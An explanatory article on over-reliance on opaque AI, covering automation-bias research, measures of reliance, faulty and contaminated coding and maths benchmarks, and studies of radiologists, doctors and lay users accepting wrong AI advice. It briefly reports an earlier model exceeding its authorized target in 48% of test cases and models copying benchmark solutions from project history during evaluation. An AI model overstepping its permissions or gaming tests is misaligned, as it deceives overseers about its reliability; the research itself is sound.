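# Over-reliance on opaque AI systems and how their hidden failures are found

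## What is over-reliance on an opaque AI system, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on an AI system means accepting its output when that output is wrong. Under-reliance, the opposite error, means rejecting output that is right. Both are older than today's AI. Aviation researchers were writing about pilots' complacency towards automatic equipment by the early 1980s, and the same concern later arose about computers in medicine, lending and programming, and most recently about chatbots. Over-reliance matters because many plans for using AI safely rely on a person to catch mistakes, which an over-reliant user fails to do. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, point out that calls for human oversight make the user the last defence against AI failures.

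An opaque AI system is one whose users cannot tell from its inner workings why it gave a particular output. Modern AI models are opaque partly because nobody wrote their rules. A programmer can write "sound the alarm if pressure exceeds 180", and anyone can read and dispute that line. The developers of a modern AI model instead write a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Any resulting rule is spread across those parameters. A large language model (a system such as ChatGPT, which learns from text to produce text) can have many billions of them, so reading through the calculation is impractical even for an engineer with full access to it. Commercial secrecy can also make a system opaque. If a company keeps the parameters and training data to itself, even a simple model is opaque to everyone outside.

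People who cannot inspect a system's reasons tend to judge it by its results, often on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. For example, a model that identifies skin cancers in photographs might be tested on 1,000 photographs with known diagnoses and score one point per correct answer. If the doctors who took the photographs tended to lay a ruler beside any mark that worried them, the model can score well by detecting rulers. The ruler is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but not where people will use the model. Patients who photograph themselves at home have no ruler, and their cameras and lighting differ too. This kind of difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. In this example, the model labels cancers as harmless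 whenever the ruler is missing. This is its failure mode, a repeatable way of going wrong under identifiable conditions. Users cannot detect the failure from the benchmark score or from the model's output, which looks the same whether the model has found a tumour or a ruler.

### Trust and reliance

The common complaint that people "trust AI too much" confuses trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is an act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The two are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who expressed more trust and more intention to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of .425, which leaves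 about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

People's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. A person with a deadline may accept the output of a tool they think poorly of because checking takes an hour, while someone who admires a system may still check everything because the stakes are high. Microsoft's guidance for product teams lists high overall trust in AI as a risk factor for over-reliance, along with low AI literacy, unfamiliar tasks and a lack of expertise in the subject. But a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of what people did. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

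### Automation bias and complacency

The best-known account of why people over-rely on machines comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly test scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term automation bias for the errors people make when they rely on a machine's cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite other evidence.

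In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment that separates the two errors. In a simulated flying task, eighty undergraduates kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reported each waypoint they passed, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

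Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average. Students without it, who had only the gauges and the map to go by, missed 0.18. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one person followed none. What makes the result so awkward for anyone who measures trust by questionnaire is that these students did not think highly of the aid. They put its reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%. Asked for an opinion, they would have sounded like sceptics. (They were also undergraduates earning course credit, so the exact rates say little about a flight deck.)

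Complacency, which means checking a machine less than one should, is a related idea, but researchers disagree on how it differs from automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), link complacency to workload. They find it when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In their account, automation bias appears in the decisions people make with imperfect aids and produces errors of both omission and commission, though it depends on some of the same processes of attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead distinguish the two by how the aid fails, linking automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. By that definition, Skitka's missed events would be complacency, and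 only the errors involving wrong instructions would count as automation bias. In Skitka's own comparison, students who faced the same events without the aid hardly missed any, which suggests that the misses were not plain inattention.

Some of this disagreement is about labels, but errors of commission are easier to find afterwards than errors of omission, because a wrong instruction leaves a record and a missing alert does not. A count of "advice accepted" will therefore miss errors of omission unless the researcher treats the absence of an alert as advice that all is well.

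### Counting the errors

The plainest measures are two rates:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / right advice given

Neither the over-reliance rate nor the under-reliance rate is useful alone, because a person can bring over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything the AI suggests, and under-reliance to zero by accepting everything.

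Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. User A accepts all of its advice and scores 90. User B accepts 95% of the right advice, which gives 85.5 correct answers, and corrects 60% of the wrong advice, which gives another 6, for a score of 91.5. (This assumes that rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong answer.) User A's over-reliance rate is 100% and User B's is 40%, but their scores differ by only 1.5 points, which a manager could not distinguish from luck over a few hundred cases.

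Then the tool's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because of a distribution shift.

| | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Score, tool 90% right | Score, tool 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 100% | 0% | 90 | 60 |
| User B | 40% | 5% | 85.5 + 6 = 91.5 | 57 + 24 = 81 |

The gap is now 21 points, though nobody's habits have changed. The difference did not show up in overall accuracy while the tool was performing well.

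An overall score can reward over-reliance as well as hide it. With these same habits, User B outscores User A only when the tool is right less than about 92% of the time. At 95%, User A scores 95 and User B scores 93.25. The better the tool, the more an overall score rewards people for not checking it. Not checking isn't irrational if the tool stays that accurate, but User A, who never disagrees with the tool, has no way of noticing if it becomes less accurate.

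Skitka's experiment has the same structure with real people in it. Students with the aid got 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for students without it, so by overall score the aid was a success. Underneath, the aided group was about 11 events ahead on the 88 where the aid was right and about six behind on the other 12. At the same rates per event, an aid that failed on one event in five, where this one failed on roughly one in eight, would have wiped out the benefit. (Students might of course have grown warier of a worse aid.)

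Composite scores of "appropriate reliance", which combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, have a similar weakness because they can rise even when people correct wrong advice no more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice drawn from more than one kind of data, adding explanations raised the composite score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

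Published over-reliance figures can also use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis compiled a list of formulas in which "over-reliance" is the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. This is a reasonable quantity, but it differs from the rate above, so comparing the two as if they were the same measure would be misleading.

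### Before and after the advice

Neither simple rate shows whether a person who gave the same wrong answer as the machine followed the machine or made the same mistake independently.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measure reliance by asking each person for an answer before and after seeing the advice. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. Each case has four possible outcomes, because either the first answer or the advice is right, and the person either keeps the first answer or switches to the advice.

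| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance |

Two fractions follow, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju set out in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

- Relative AI reliance = positive AI reliance / (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)
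- Relative self-reliance = positive self-reliance / (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the AI's advice was wrong.

Suppose two people each receive wrong advice from an AI system on ten yes-or-no questions, and each ends up with the system's answer on six. Both have an over-reliance rate of 60%. But the first person had already given the same six wrong answers before seeing the advice and kept the right answer on the other four, so their relative self-reliance is 4 out of 4. The second had answered all ten correctly and switched to the wrong answer on six, so theirs is 4 out of 10. The advice misled only the second person. The first needs better training in the subject, which warnings about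 AI will not provide.

For numerical estimates, the usual equivalent is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person's estimate moves divided by its original distance from the machine's estimate. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This does not measure whether the person should have moved.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple view of reliance and ten used the before-and-after view. Two used a third scheme, which sorts all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer into beneficial and detrimental effects of the technology. Twenty recruited crowd workers or other lay users, and seven simulated the AI. The before-and-after design also has a drawback, because it makes people think before they see the machine's answer, while much software shows the answer straight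 away. People who have just committed to an opinion may well defend it harder than people who never formed one.

A deeper limit is that measuring reliance this way requires a first answer from the person. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), assume that people can make their own prediction for each case, and find it difficult to conceive of reliance otherwise. This assumption lets them compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of human and machine information. It is fair for a loan officer or a radiologist. But a biologist who asks a model for the shape of a protein that nobody has measured may have no prediction to record, and often has no known answer to check the advice against.

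### What changes with language models

All of these measures assume one case, one piece of advice, one decision and a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that conversation with a language model meets none of these assumptions. They still treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and they distinguish it from over-dependence, the long-term habit of handing over one's own judgement and learning. In a conversation, a user asks, refines and asks again, so there is no clear moment of decision. By the tenth exchange, the model's wording may have shaped the question as well as the answer, leaving no unaided judgement to compare with the user's final one.

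The output is also harder to score. A page of text can have correct facts but faulty logic, and a reader may use its outline but discard its numbers. People also use the same system to fix a program and to decide whether to leave a marriage, and only the first has anything like a correct answer. The prose is equally fluent in both cases, even when it is false, and models tend to produce answers that match what the user already believes. Checking a long answer takes work, so *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), Microsoft's follow-up review, strongly emphasizes making answers easier to verify.

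Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements for the single accept-or-reject count. One group measures how much of the model's wording remains in the user's final draft, by sentence and by paragraph, and how that share changes over a session. These are good measures of reliance, but they do not by themselves measure over-reliance, since copying a correct paragraph is not a mistake. Another group measures checking, such as whether users open the cited sources or ask follow-up questions. Heavy use with little checking is a warning sign even when the answers happen to be right, so tracking both would flag User A in the good months, which no score could do.

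One proposal is to judge reliance by outcomes when no answer key exists. Over-reliance would mean relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted, and under-reliance would mean going without it and failing when only the model would have brought success. This approach is appealing for personal advice, but outcomes also depend on luck. Someone who follows sound career advice and then loses the job in a recession would count as over-reliant, while someone who follows bad advice and gets lucky would not. The definition of under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which is usually impossible. Outcome measures probably work best over many users, where luck averages out, and badly for any one decision.

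The same paper also uses a cruder measure, a count of reported incidents. Three language models labeled 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for over-reliance, and only unanimous labels were kept. Reported cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as the use of AI spread, while over-reliance remained a persistent share of all incidents. The count includes only harm that somebody noticed and reported. According to the paper, hard evidence on language models is still thin, partly because suitable measures are lacking.

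When a right answer exists, their most practical proposal is to plant errors. The researcher adds known mistakes to the model's output, records which ones users accept, and plots how often people rely on a statement against how often such statements are true. Because the researcher knows how much of the advice was wrong, they can again calculate the plain over-reliance rate, the share of wrong advice that users accept, sentence by sentence.

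## Why do benchmark gains lead people to trust a system?

People who use a language model at work have no planted errors to count, so they tend to take an error rate from a benchmark, and developers encourage this. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its flagship language model, in September 2026, it told users they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". As evidence, it described a new test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%.

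To get from that 0% to leaving Astra alone with a company's files, a user has to believe four things:

1. The score is correct, meaning that the test counted good behaviour as good and bad behaviour as bad.
2. The score measures the ability in its name, which here is staying within one's permissions.
3. The ability carries over from the test to the user's own task.
4. What holds on average also holds for the piece of work in front of the user.

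People rarely spell these out because a good score seems to provide all four at once. But a correct score can measure something narrower than its name suggests, and a system that does well on average can still fail in the one case that matters.

### Errors in the tests

Benchmark answer keys can be wrong, though people readily assume they are right because experts usually wrote or checked them. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. Each task comes from a real issue in a public Python project. The model receives the issue report and the code from before the fix, writes a change, and passes if all the hidden tests succeed. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, threw out the faulty ones and kept 500 under the name SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of model launches.

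OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task's tests check fixes for three bugs, two of which are missing from its description.

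Those 82 tasks are about a sixth of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so in that case further gains would be weak evidence of better programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, which its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes as a "clearer signal" of advanced coding ability. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after auditing the new test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated screen flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. A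 separate panel, with five engineers per task, confirmed 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specify a single space where the hidden test expects two.

Mathematics has had the same trouble. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the final count was 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), of which the corrected version of 12 June fixed 135 and dropped 12.

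Many of these faults cause right answers to be marked wrong, which makes models look worse than they are and could just as well lead to under-reliance. But some make models look better than they are. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged that the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests so limited that an incomplete fix would pass. When a test requires a detail that can't be worked out from the question, a model can still pass if it has memorized the answer.

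### Test answers in the training data

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may have learned them before it is tested. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone cheating. The bug reports used in SWE-bench were on public websites, along with the fixes and release notes, before the benchmark existed. A developer who collects public code to train a model to program will collect the answers too. Publishing the benchmark creates more copies, as people discuss the tasks and post solutions.

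OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting was added around version 4.1 of the software.

To check how much of the benchmark other models had already seen, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to find a prompt that would bring out details it had not supplied. All three models reproduced some task descriptions or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID number, produced the exact corrected line of code and its location. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that every model tested had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised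 their scores.

Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI systems, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 after it found that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's version history. When the firm replaced it with another test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Neither product had changed, but a buyer who relied on the ranking would now have picked Codex instead of Claude Code.

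Benchmark designers can keep problems private, put them behind a password, or add a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find the file and exclude it from training. All of these protections depend on people being careful for as long as the benchmark is in use. Scientific datasets can also leak, when the training data contains near-copies of the test cases.

### What the score is a score of

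Even if a benchmark's answers are right and nobody has seen them beforehand, the score may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found patterns in the choice of concepts, tasks and scoring that undermine the claims people make from the results.

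FrontierMath shows how much the meaning of a score can depend on the answer format. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is billed as research-level mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 88% on the corrected version. But a model gets credit for submitting a short program that returns the right answer, often a single whole number, so it can get full marks even when the argument behind the answer is bad.

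In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark closer to what a mathematician would call research. They chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and required a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none. "Research-level mathematics" would be a fair label for either test, even though one uses problems with known answers and the other uses unsolved ones, so their scores shouldn't be expected to match.

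A score also depends on the software around the model, which developers call a harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model on the same private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for Astra that preserve its private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

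| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher in OpenAI's preferred harness with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize doesn't call either score the true one. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while OpenAI's harness measures how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the first score came from OpenAI's harness and the second from the standard one. TNW admits it printed the comparison too. In the standard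 harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over 7.8%.

Users face a similar problem, because their setup is rarely the one that was tested. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which changing the scaffold moved a model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. The choice of hosting company affected scores even more. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of hard science questions through two hosting companies and below 40% through two others, although customers of all four would believe they were using the same model.

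### From the benchmark to one piece of work

With people, it is often reasonable to generalise from a test. Someone who can prove theorems can probably also work out the rules of a simple video game. AI systems' abilities are less even. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the higher number, blamed the harness and raised the score to 38.3% by letting the model keep its reasoning and a summary of its past. That is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. A user who inferred from the mathematics that the model could be trusted with simple puzzles would have been wrong under both settings. Stress tests of medical benchmarks have found that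 good performance sometimes does not carry over even to a slightly altered version of the same task.

Even on tasks like those in the test, an average score does little to predict whether a single attempt will succeed. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success.

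If a model ran the same small risk of failure in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or a little over an hour and a half in this case. The actual figure is 27 minutes, which means that the model fails a fair share of short tasks while completing some very long ones. Users therefore can't assume that it will succeed at a task just because the task is short.

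Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's five-hour figure, which is for a 50% success rate, with the longest stretches for which people let its coding agent, Claude Code, run unattended. Only one stretch in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR measures task difficulty and Anthropic measures elapsed time. The conclusion also depends heavily on the 50% threshold. At an 80% success rate the horizon is only 27 minutes, and compared with that, 42 minutes doesn't seem overly cautious.

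Accuracy per step can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, the job has 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To get 90% of such jobs right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they all fell in the same 5% of jobs, the agent would complete the other 95% perfectly, and its accuracy per step would still be 95%. Agents also notice and repair some of their own mistakes. So an agent that is 95% accurate per step could finish about a third of its jobs correctly or nearly all of them, and the only way to find out is to count the jobs it finishes correctly.

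### Why scientists are ready to believe the score

Scientists know better than most people that a measurement can mislead. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett try to explain why scientists might trust AI tools anyway. They reviewed recent papers on how AI could improve research and found four roles that scientists imagine for it.

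| Role | Stage of research | What scientists hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Designing a study | A tool that reads and summarizes more papers than a person can, and suggests hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Collecting data | Artificial data where real data are expensive, including stand-ins for human participants |
| Quant | Analysing data | Patterns in datasets too large or complex for people |
| Arbiter | Peer review | Fast, unbiased judgements of which papers are good and which results will replicate |

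In every role, the AI is supposed to make up for a human weakness, such as limited time or bias. But a scientist who uses a tool because they distrust their own judgement is poorly placed to use that judgement to check the tool. Messeri and Crockett also cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective, called for deliberation, or came with a heavy workload, all of which apply to scientific research.

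They argue that this trust leads to three illusions. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, which is believing that you understand something better than you do. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may feel that they understand it, but even an accurate model may have little to do with the process that produced the data. For example, a skin-cancer model could reach 97% accuracy by detecting rulers in the images, which would teach scientists nothing about cancer.

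The illusion of exploratory breadth is mistaking the questions that AI tools can test for all the questions worth testing. Messeri and Crockett compare this with the rise of online studies in social science, when questionnaires became more common because they are easy to put online, and measures of what people actually do became rarer. The illusion of objectivity is believing that a tool has no point of view, or can represent everyone's, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it. A psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model runs this risk.

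Messeri and Crockett's argument is conceptual. They did not measure what scientists believed before and after using an AI tool, and the evidence they cite comes from other settings. In one study, people recruited online said they understood a phenomenon better after merely learning that scientists understood it. Scientists may well react to an accurate model in the same way, but someone would have to test that. Messeri and Crockett also claim that better AI will not remove the illusions. This seems right for the illusion of explanatory depth, since a more accurate model makes the mistake more tempting. It is less obvious for the illusion of objectivity, where broader training data might help with part of the problem.

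Crockett (2026) warns in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that companies keep adjusting their commercial models without telling users what they changed, so a published score may describe a system that no longer exists. OpenAI has also not disclosed the training data for its GPT models, so outsiders cannot check it directly for contamination. Crockett recommends tools built for specific scientific tasks and open-source models with clear documentation. A research group can keep an open model fixed for the length of a study and, if the training data are public, search them for the test questions, although how the model produces its answers remains opaque.

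### What people do as they gain experience

Benchmarks may not be the main source of trust. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth. If users had been responding to launch-day scores, it would probably have jumped when new models came out. The pattern looks more like people getting used to a tool, although it describes only the longest one in a thousand stretches of work.

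By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. In the same data, people with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. They stop it partway in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

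People may become complacent and stop checking a system after it has worked well for a while. The rise in interruptions seems to count against this, but not every interruption is a correction. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct Claude in about 3% of turns.

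Anthropic prefers another reading, that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, and approving every action doesn't guarantee careful review, since people can click "yes" without reading. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default they never liked. People who dislike the tool probably stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

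The data don't show which of the two readings is right, because they include counts of approvals and interruptions but not of mistakes. A person who interrupts in 9% of turns could be catching nearly every error or hardly any. To find out, Anthropic would need the plain over-reliance rate. Errors are also easier to catch in software, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, while a historian or a doctor often has no such test.

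Anthropic estimates that, among customers who build their own products on its models, a human has some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic sensibly explains that nobody can approve hundreds of steps one at a time, but this means people watch least closely when the work is hardest to get right.

### What a rising score does justify

Despite these faults, benchmarks do reflect large improvements in the models. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Errors in a programming test can't raise scores on puzzle games, so when scores rise together on tests with unrelated flaws, the most likely common cause is that the models have become more capable. There is also evidence outside benchmarks. Adamczewski and Bloom list several open problems in mathematics for which people announced AI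 solutions in 2026. One is the unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI announced in May that an AI had disproved it.

There are two reasons for caution even here. Developers know which benchmarks people watch and can train for all of them, so the tests are not fully independent. People also announce successes but not failures, so nobody outside the companies knows how many open problems the models were given and failed to solve. This is one reason Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list of 68 in advance.

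Rising benchmark scores are a good reason to expect a new model to do better than the last one, on average, on tasks like those in the tests, and to retry a task that last year's model failed. They don't show how often the model will succeed at a different task in different software, or whether a particular answer is wrong. A laboratory that wants a success rate for its own work could take 200 past cases with known, unpublished answers, run them through the system exactly as its staff would use it, and count the mistakes.

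## How often do people accept wrong AI output, and does expertise protect them?

A laboratory that knows its system's error rate still needs to know how many errors its staff will catch. In one cockpit scenario that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran in the 1990s, the automation falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared on the instruments. Inexperience can't explain these mistakes, because the pilots were professionals.

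*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested the effect of experience more directly. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with a suggested grade shown beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and had made 12 of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
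|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but the more experienced ones did much better when it was wrong. Even so, the very experienced group, which had only five radiologists, correctly graded fewer than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

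### When the right answer is "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer, whereas most experiments on advice push them to pick an answer. Across the five, 3,132 people recruited online faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. The researchers picked details that text on the web rarely mentions so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up, and it got almost every question wrong.

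In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, they could ask to see one of three answers the model had given earlier, and in Study 4 they saw an answer whether or not they asked for it. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

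| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid half of Study 3, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, 87% of the responses were wrong. If people had used the model's answers only for questions they would otherwise have declined, the share of right answers would not have fallen. It fell by more than half, so people must have replaced answers they knew, or could have guessed, with the model's.

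Participants were also more confident with AI. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, the average on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among paid participants, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

Payment helped a little. In Study 3 it reduced how often people consulted the model from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six, and in all three paid studies it raised the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but the data did not support this. Payment made people slightly more willing to decline with or without AI, and AI's own effect on declining remained. At the Study 3 averages, a person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule and a person without it about 3 cents, while someone who left every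 question blank would have lost nothing.

The marking probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy because it accepted some very vague answers. For the question about the vehicle, the right answer was a blue Toyota Aygo, but "a car" also counted. The model named a Fiat 500, so someone who had no idea and wrote "a car" scored a point, while someone who copied the model's more specific answer presumably did not. The marking does not affect the main result, which is a very large effect on how often people declined.

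The film quiz paid only small amounts, so participants had less at stake than in a decision they cared about, and they had no particular expertise to protect them from accepting wrong AI output.

### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional resources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according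 to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

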